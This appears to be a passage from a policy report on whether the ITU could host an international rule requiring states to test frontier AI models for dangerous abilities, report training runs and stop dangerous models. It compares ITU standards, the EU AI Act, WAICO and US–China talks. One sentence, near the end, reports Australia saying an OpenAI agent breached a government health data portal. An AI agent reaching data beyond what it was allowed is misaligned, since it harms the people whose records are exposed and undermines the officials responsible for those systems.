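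For AI, this route has two weaknesses. The agreement covers goods, while a model that people use over the Internet looks more like a service, for which the trade rules are looser. The agreement also affects only the content of rules that governments choose to make, and does not oblige them to make any. It could even create difficulties for a government with strict safety tests, because a trading partner might ask why the government had not used F.748.44. The government could reasonably answer that a benchmark of general quality is an ineffective way to detect a dangerous model.

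### Taking the testing duty through EU law

Part two of the sample rule requires states to have a model tested and to share the results. EU law is the best available route for this part, because the AI Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act does not contain the protocols, so an international standard could supply them.

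If several governments proposed a standard in January 2027 on testing AI for hacking abilities, the ITU's study group on security could take it up. If the work took as long as it did for F.748.57, the study group would approve the standard in about March 2029, provided that no government at the meeting opposed it. Members might well refuse to work on a test for biological weapons, because it has no link to telecommunications.

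The standard would still have no special status in the EU, where a harmonised standard has to come from one of three European organisations at the Commission's request. One of these is ETSI, which specialises in telecommunications and could adopt the ITU's text as its own. The Commission would then assess it and publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. This could easily take another year.

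After that, a developer that followed the standard would be presumed to have met the part of its legal duty that the standard covers. A developer that used a different method would have to show the Commission that it was adequate. Most companies prefer to avoid having to do this, so a standard with this status is close to compulsory in practice.

The company from the first section, with its training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, would be well above the Act's threshold. If it planned to sell its model in Europe, it would test the model's hacking abilities using the ITU method and document the results. The Commission could then check them and restrict sales if the risk was too great.

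This would achieve much but not all of part two. The Commission would have no duty to pass the results to governments outside the EU. A developer that kept a model for its own use, or sold it only in other markets, would escape the requirement. The obligation would also come entirely from EU law, and the EU could write its own testing method without involving the ITU.

The ITU would contribute by making the same method available to other countries. If India, Brazil and South Korea referred to it in their laws, a developer could test a model once and use the results in all three countries. California's frontier AI law gives international standards a weaker role. It requires large developers to describe how they incorporate these standards into their safety frameworks, but not to adopt any particular one.

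### Are standards where AI governance is made?

Several people at the Geneva summit argued that standards matter more than treaties. Bilel Jamoussi, the deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau, called them the most practical entry point for cooperation on AI governance. Anja Kaspersen of the engineering association IEEE said that the most consequential decisions are "not made primarily in treaties" and pointed to choices about technical architecture and standards. Both work for organisations that write standards, so they have an interest in this view.

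The EU's AI law supports part of the argument for working through standards. Legislators required developers to use state-of-the-art tests but left specialists to decide which tests qualify. If the specialists choose a weak test, a dangerous model can pass it lawfully. The specialists may therefore have more influence over a particular model than the legislators do.

But the method matters only because the law requires a test, and a standard cannot impose that requirement or settle what should happen when a model fails. Specialists can measure how often a model breaks into a practice network, but it is a job for governments to decide that 5 per cent is acceptable and 20 per cent is not, because that means weighing public safety against a company's investment. A standard without a law behind it would add almost nothing to the third part of the sample rule, the duty to stop.

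Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general at the time, took a more modest position at the same summit. He said binding global frameworks were out of reach in the present climate, which left "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that reach users everywhere. His remark does not commit the next leadership, since the Doha conference elected Adel Darwish to succeed him. The new term starts on 15 January 2027, according to InfoCom. The remark still describes the EU route well, in which a regional law affects developers elsewhere because they want European customers. It also implies that an ITU standard will be only as strong as the national laws that use it.

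### Chinese leadership and other standards bodies

Chinese institutions are prominent in the ITU's work on foundation models. Besides the benchmark project, Chinese representatives lead a new expert group on AI in robots and other physical machines. The group on the identity of AI agents has wider support, from Thales and the French and Korean governments as well as Huawei and China Mobile.

Chinese authorship does not make a standard bad. Other members can comment on a draft, and any laboratory can check whether a reading test measures reading. The imbalance also exists partly because others do not take part. Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's security study group, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while China has planned and organised its participation.

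Leadership matters more in choosing what to measure. The members who propose the work items have so far concentrated on performance, which is useful to companies that sell or buy models. No comparable effort exists on dangerous capabilities. Tests of those capabilities would also face a serious trust problem. An American developer might accept a reading benchmark from CAICT but would be very reluctant to follow a Chinese-led procedure for probing an unreleased model's ability to attack networks. A Chinese developer would be just as reluctant to follow an American-led procedure. A standard on dangerous capabilities would probably need editors from both countries or from neither.

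The ITU competes with other bodies that write AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC have a joint committee on AI, and IEEE writes its own AI standards. According to the ITU, a shared database lists more than 800 AI standards and technical publications from the four organisations. In 2023 ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under it. The standard covers a company's procedures and does not include tests of its models for dangerous abilities, but Anthropic's certification shows that at least one frontier developer will seek certification under a non-ITU standard when no law requires it.

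If several standards overlap, a developer could choose the easiest. The ITU, ISO and the IEC try to prevent this by coordinating their work, and they have held an annual summit on AI standards since 2024. They can also publish a common text, as they did for the video compression that most phones use. Companies adopted that standard worldwide because their devices had to play one another's videos, but AI developers have no such technical need to use the same safety test.

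AI companies, specialist research groups and government institutes such as Britain's have much of the practical knowledge about testing for dangerous capabilities. A government that wanted a common testing method soon would do better to start with the institutes, which can try it on real models and correct its faults within months. The government could then take a finished text to the ITU and to the joint committee of ISO and the IEC. If another government blocked the text in the ITU, the institutes could keep using the method, and national laws could still refer to it.

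## Which states would support the ITU as host

A government that proposed the sample rule at the ITU would probably seek support first from developing countries. They have most of the votes, and many complain that richer states make the rules on AI without them. But what they want from the ITU has little to do with frontier models, so the sponsor would have to work out what to offer them.

### The 118 states outside the main AI initiatives

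For its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence counted the states that had joined each of a sample of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. The sample included the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul safety summits, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 states had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. None were in the UN's Western group.

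The count of 118 states outside all seven initiatives is now out of date. In February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations signed a declaration on AI at a summit in New Delhi, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 89 countries. Only 75 states belonged to any of the seven initiatives in 2024, so if all 89 are UN members, at least 14 of them must come from the 118. Counting the declaration as well would therefore leave at most 104 states outside. The UN does not appear to have published a new count.

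The complaint itself is harder to dismiss, because signing a declaration is different from helping to write it. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that officials sent to EU delegations with the number of participating countries still blank. The three late signatories could only accept the text as it stood. The ITU said in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that more than 100 countries had no meaningful voice in AI governance. India and the African Union, however, had played an active part in the Paris summit that year.

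### What the ITU offers developing countries

All 118 states belong to the ITU and make up 61 per cent of its membership. If they had all been among the 179 states in Doha and had voted together, they would have been two votes short of the 120 needed to amend the Constitution.

Regional groups make those votes easier to use, because a country with few specialists can sign a joint proposal instead of writing its own. The ITU's *World Telecommunication Development Conference 2025 (WTDC-25) Provisional Final Report* describes six regional meetings that prepared positions before the conference in Baku. African members wanted the ITU's study questions to reflect AI and affordability. Members in Asia and the Pacific proposed using AI to manage disasters, and the group of mostly post-Soviet states wanted study groups to take up AI and the metaverse. The report's summary of the six meetings includes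 no proposal to limit or test frontier models.

The ITU also offers training and technical help. In Baku, Egypt proposed an AI resolution that directs the ITU's development sector to provide both, mainly to developing countries. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that Egyptian delegates answered the concerns of regional groups and individual countries during more than ten days of talks and 12 formal sessions. Like other ITU resolutions, it puts no duty on AI developers, although the article calls it a "binding recommendation". Egypt will also chair the study group on digital transformation, which has AI as one of its core themes, until 2029.

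Egypt's success shows that a developing country can lead an AI negotiation in the ITU and win consensus. But Egypt's supporters might not back the sample rule, since the resolution promised them help and required very little of them.

### A preference for the ITU or for the UN

Speakers have used almost the same argument for three organisations. At an ITU policy forum in September 2026, Sebastian Bastian, a Bahamian minister, said that small island states should be "at the table helping to shape" digital policy, according to IT-Online's *Global dialogue shapes unified digital policy priorities* (2026). IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that in July 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance gave every country "a seat at the table". Eleven days later he used the phrase again in Shanghai, at the launch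 of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025. Kazakhstan's president said there that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The Global Dialogue is the closest UN alternative to the ITU. The General Assembly created it by consensus, and nearly 170 states attended its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A second session is due in New York in May 2027. According to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the most common theme in the statements was access to AI technology and the ability to govern it. The participants said very little about which forum should stop AI from becoming a danger to peace or security.

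Written submissions before the meeting followed the same pattern. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). These rankings cover governments in general, not just developing countries. Still, a sponsor who presented the sample rule purely as a safety measure would be emphasizing a goal that governments as a group ranked below capacity-building.

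Many states are also joining several organisations at once. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists Algeria, Brazil, China, Cuba, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Senegal and South Africa among the first WAICO signatories. All nine also won seats on the ITU Council for 2027 to 2030.

Developing countries therefore seem to prefer open membership and practical help to any particular host. The ITU has an advantage where AI depends on networks, because it already works with these countries' communications ministries. Other organisations can compete on training. President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars in July 2026, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The UN is also discussing an AI fund, though Annalena Baerbock, then president of the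 General Assembly, thought it too early to give figures, according to Donmez's *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (2026).

### Whether small delegations can use their votes

Delegations differ in knowledge even though their votes are equal. Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, told the Global Dialogue that countries of the global South commonly lack capacity in technical assessment, safety audits and standard-setting. 王 and 陈 (2026) reported his remarks for China's state news agency in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*. The shortage he describes is real, although he has an interest in presenting China as the country that can fill the gap.

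For example, when states negotiate the testing method under the sample rule, a developer's government might propose ten attempts at each dangerous task. A telecommunications official who does not know that ten attempts can easily miss a rare ability may vote for a test that a dangerous model could pass.

Small delegations also struggle to attend every meeting. The steering committee in Baku had instructions to avoid overlapping sessions as far as possible because some delegations were small. A country with two delegates could hardly have followed all 12 sessions on Egypt's resolution as well as the talks on money, study groups and regional projects.

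Small states have some ways around this. A regional group can send one well-prepared specialist to speak for dozens of members, and a chair can shape an agenda without a large team. In Baku, Fiji chaired the committee on the development sector's working methods and Nigeria chaired the group that drafted the conference's declaration.

The UN's scientific panel on AI could also help. Its 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, serve in their personal capacity, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. In its preliminary report, the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It could explain to every delegation why ten attempts are too few, but it has no role in approving a treaty. The ITU holds treaty conferences but has little of the panel's knowledge, so developing countries would gain most from using the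 two together.

A vote therefore helps states bargain over a package or reject it more than it helps them write its technical details. At the AI for Good summit, an interviewer asked Baerbock how the UN could give the global South more than "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker.

### The United States and the ITU's leadership

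The United States supports the ITU as a manager of radio frequencies and a writer of standards. In 2022 President Biden's administration backed Doreen Bogdan-Martin for secretary-general, and she defeated a Russian candidate, as AP's *US candidate to lead UN telecoms agency after US-Russia race* reported. She received 139 votes to his 25. Her nearly unanimous re-election in Doha in November 2026 suggests that her support has broadened.

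According to Business News This Week, the conference also elected Eric Fournier to head the Radiocommunication Bureau and Nele Leosk to head the development bureau, and re-elected Seizo Onoe as head of the standardization bureau. American and Chinese candidates both won seats on the Radio Regulations Board.

The United States takes a very different position on AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. Before his summit with Xi a year later, Trump said that he opposed new restrictions that could slow AI development, but that American authorities could step in when necessary, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). The United States did endorse the New Delhi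 Declaration, as did China, but Fortune (2026) described it as non-binding.

Having an American as ITU secretary-general does not resolve this conflict. Bogdan-Martin could assure her own government that the secretariat would handle notices competently and keep them confidential. But she has no vote at a treaty conference, and the United States objects to international bodies having authority over AI, whoever runs them.

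### China and its new organisation

China has influence in the ITU through its companies and research institutes, which lead much of the standards work on foundation models. But it has put its largest diplomatic effort on AI into WAICO, which is based in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founding agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

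Twenty-nine states signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China said the organisation would focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in the global South.

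WAICO would compete with the ITU for the attention of developing countries, since both offer training and cooperation. It is less clearly a competitor for binding rules, because the published descriptions of the agreement mention no duty to notify other states of a training run or to stop a dangerous model. Members could negotiate such duties later, but the United States is not a member, so China would have to agree to restrain its companies without any promise from its main rival.

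Xi has called for keeping AI under human control. He has also warned against stretching the idea of national security in AI, while American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips. China could therefore support an ITU safety rule in principle but ask for easier access to chips in return. It would probably resist a rule that used chip licences to reward compliance, because the United States largely controls those licences.

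### The European Union and Russia

The EU needs the ITU less than most, because its AI Act already applies to developers that sell in Europe. In its statement to the Global Dialogue, the EU called for human-centric AI grounded in international human rights law, as EJIL: Talk! notes. By contrast, the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom.

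This difference could divide the coalition that a sponsor would need. The EU has no vote in the ITU, but its 27 members do, and they would be natural allies on testing and notification because their companies already have similar duties. States could agree on a rule based on computing operations and test results without settling their dispute over human rights, which is an advantage over broader AI principles. European governments would still have to accept the ITU as the place to make such a rule, and they showed little interest in reopening the ITRs.

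Russia is the most willing of the four powers to negotiate treaties in the ITU, as its regional group showed over the ITRs. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that Russia was also among the first to sign the WAICO agreement, under which members would treat the UN as the central platform for cooperation. The article says that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but this date may apply only to the government decree that approved it for Russia. Russia also promotes its approach to AI in the UN dialogue and in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

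Russia's support would bring few benefits because it has none of the leading frontier developers and won no seat on the new ITU Council. If Russia became the main sponsor of an AI rule, Western governments would probably remember its 2012 proposals on the Internet and suspect a similar aim. A country such as Egypt or Brazil would make a better sponsor.

### The rival hosts

The United States and China are also talking directly. At their September 2026 summit they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical, but the White House says "Super Intelligence" where China says "AI". In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating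 and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

This overlaps with the sample rule but includes none of its duties. The sample rule requires notice before training, while a message about an incident would come after something had gone wrong. Exchanging advice on tests would not oblige either government to run them or to share a bad result, and neither government has mentioned a duty to stop.

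Even the incident channel needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree when to notify each other, and probably appoint technical staff. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

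The table compares these talks with the other possible hosts. "Binding force" refers to what each could require of states at present.

| Host | Members | Binding force | Do the United States and China take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | 194 states | Treaties bind states that accept them, but none regulates frontier models | Both are members, and neither has proposed a binding AI rule there |
| UN General Assembly process | All 193 UN members; nearly 170 states attended the first Dialogue | None | Both are UN members, but the United States rejects global governance of AI |
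| Council of Europe convention | Open to its 46 members, states that helped to negotiate it, and others by invitation | Binds states that ratify it, with exclusions for defence and most research | The United States signed in 2024; China was not among the negotiators |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | No duties on frontier models announced | China only |
| US–China talks | Two states | None announced | Both |

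None of the five possible hosts combines wide membership, existing duties on frontier models and the participation of both leading states. Only the Council of Europe's convention has binding rules written for AI, but those rules do little to control training. The United States signed the convention under a previous president, whose policy differed from the current one's. The bilateral talks include both leading states but have produced no public obligations.

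### Including everyone or binding the leading states

If only the United States and China accepted a sample rule, it would cover most of the frontier models that outsiders know about. If every other ITU member accepted it but those two did not, it would cover very few frontier models. For the duty to stop, their participation therefore matters far more than the support of a large majority of members.

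Under a rule between two states, developers could move training to a third country, and other governments would have no right to see notices about models that might harm them. Australia, for instance, said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported. Australia is not part of the US–China channel, so it would depend on Washington to pass on a warning.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 suggests how a small negotiation can become a wide agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, other states secured changes, and nearly every country has since joined. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology.

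That bargain is hard to copy for AI because the sample rule would restrict the countries that already have frontier developers, while most other states would have nothing to give up. Developing countries could offer their votes and approval, but neither would compensate an American or Chinese company for abandoning a model. Their markets, minerals and sites for data centres are worth more. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence points out that the materials for AI come from all over the world. But these countries compete with one another for investment, so any that withheld its resources might lose business to a neighbour.

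One response is to use more than one host. Brookings, an American research institute, argues for many linked centres, so that a failure in one does not stop the rest. Similarly, Baerbock said in July that countries did not have to wait for a structure that all 193 UN members agreed on. For the sample rule, the United States and China could negotiate the duty to stop while the ITU registered notices and trained officials in other countries to read them. This would be quicker than seeking one agreement on everything, but the ITU's work would not replace a deal between the two leading states.

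The order of negotiation would matter to developing countries. If the United States and China settled the terms before bringing them to the ITU, the other members would receive a nearly finished text, as the late signatories did in New Delhi. They could reasonably ask for something in exchange for their votes, such as access to incident notices, places for their specialists on testing teams, and paid training. Meeting these requests would cost little compared with a frontier training run and would not weaken the duties on the two countries whose companies build most of the models.
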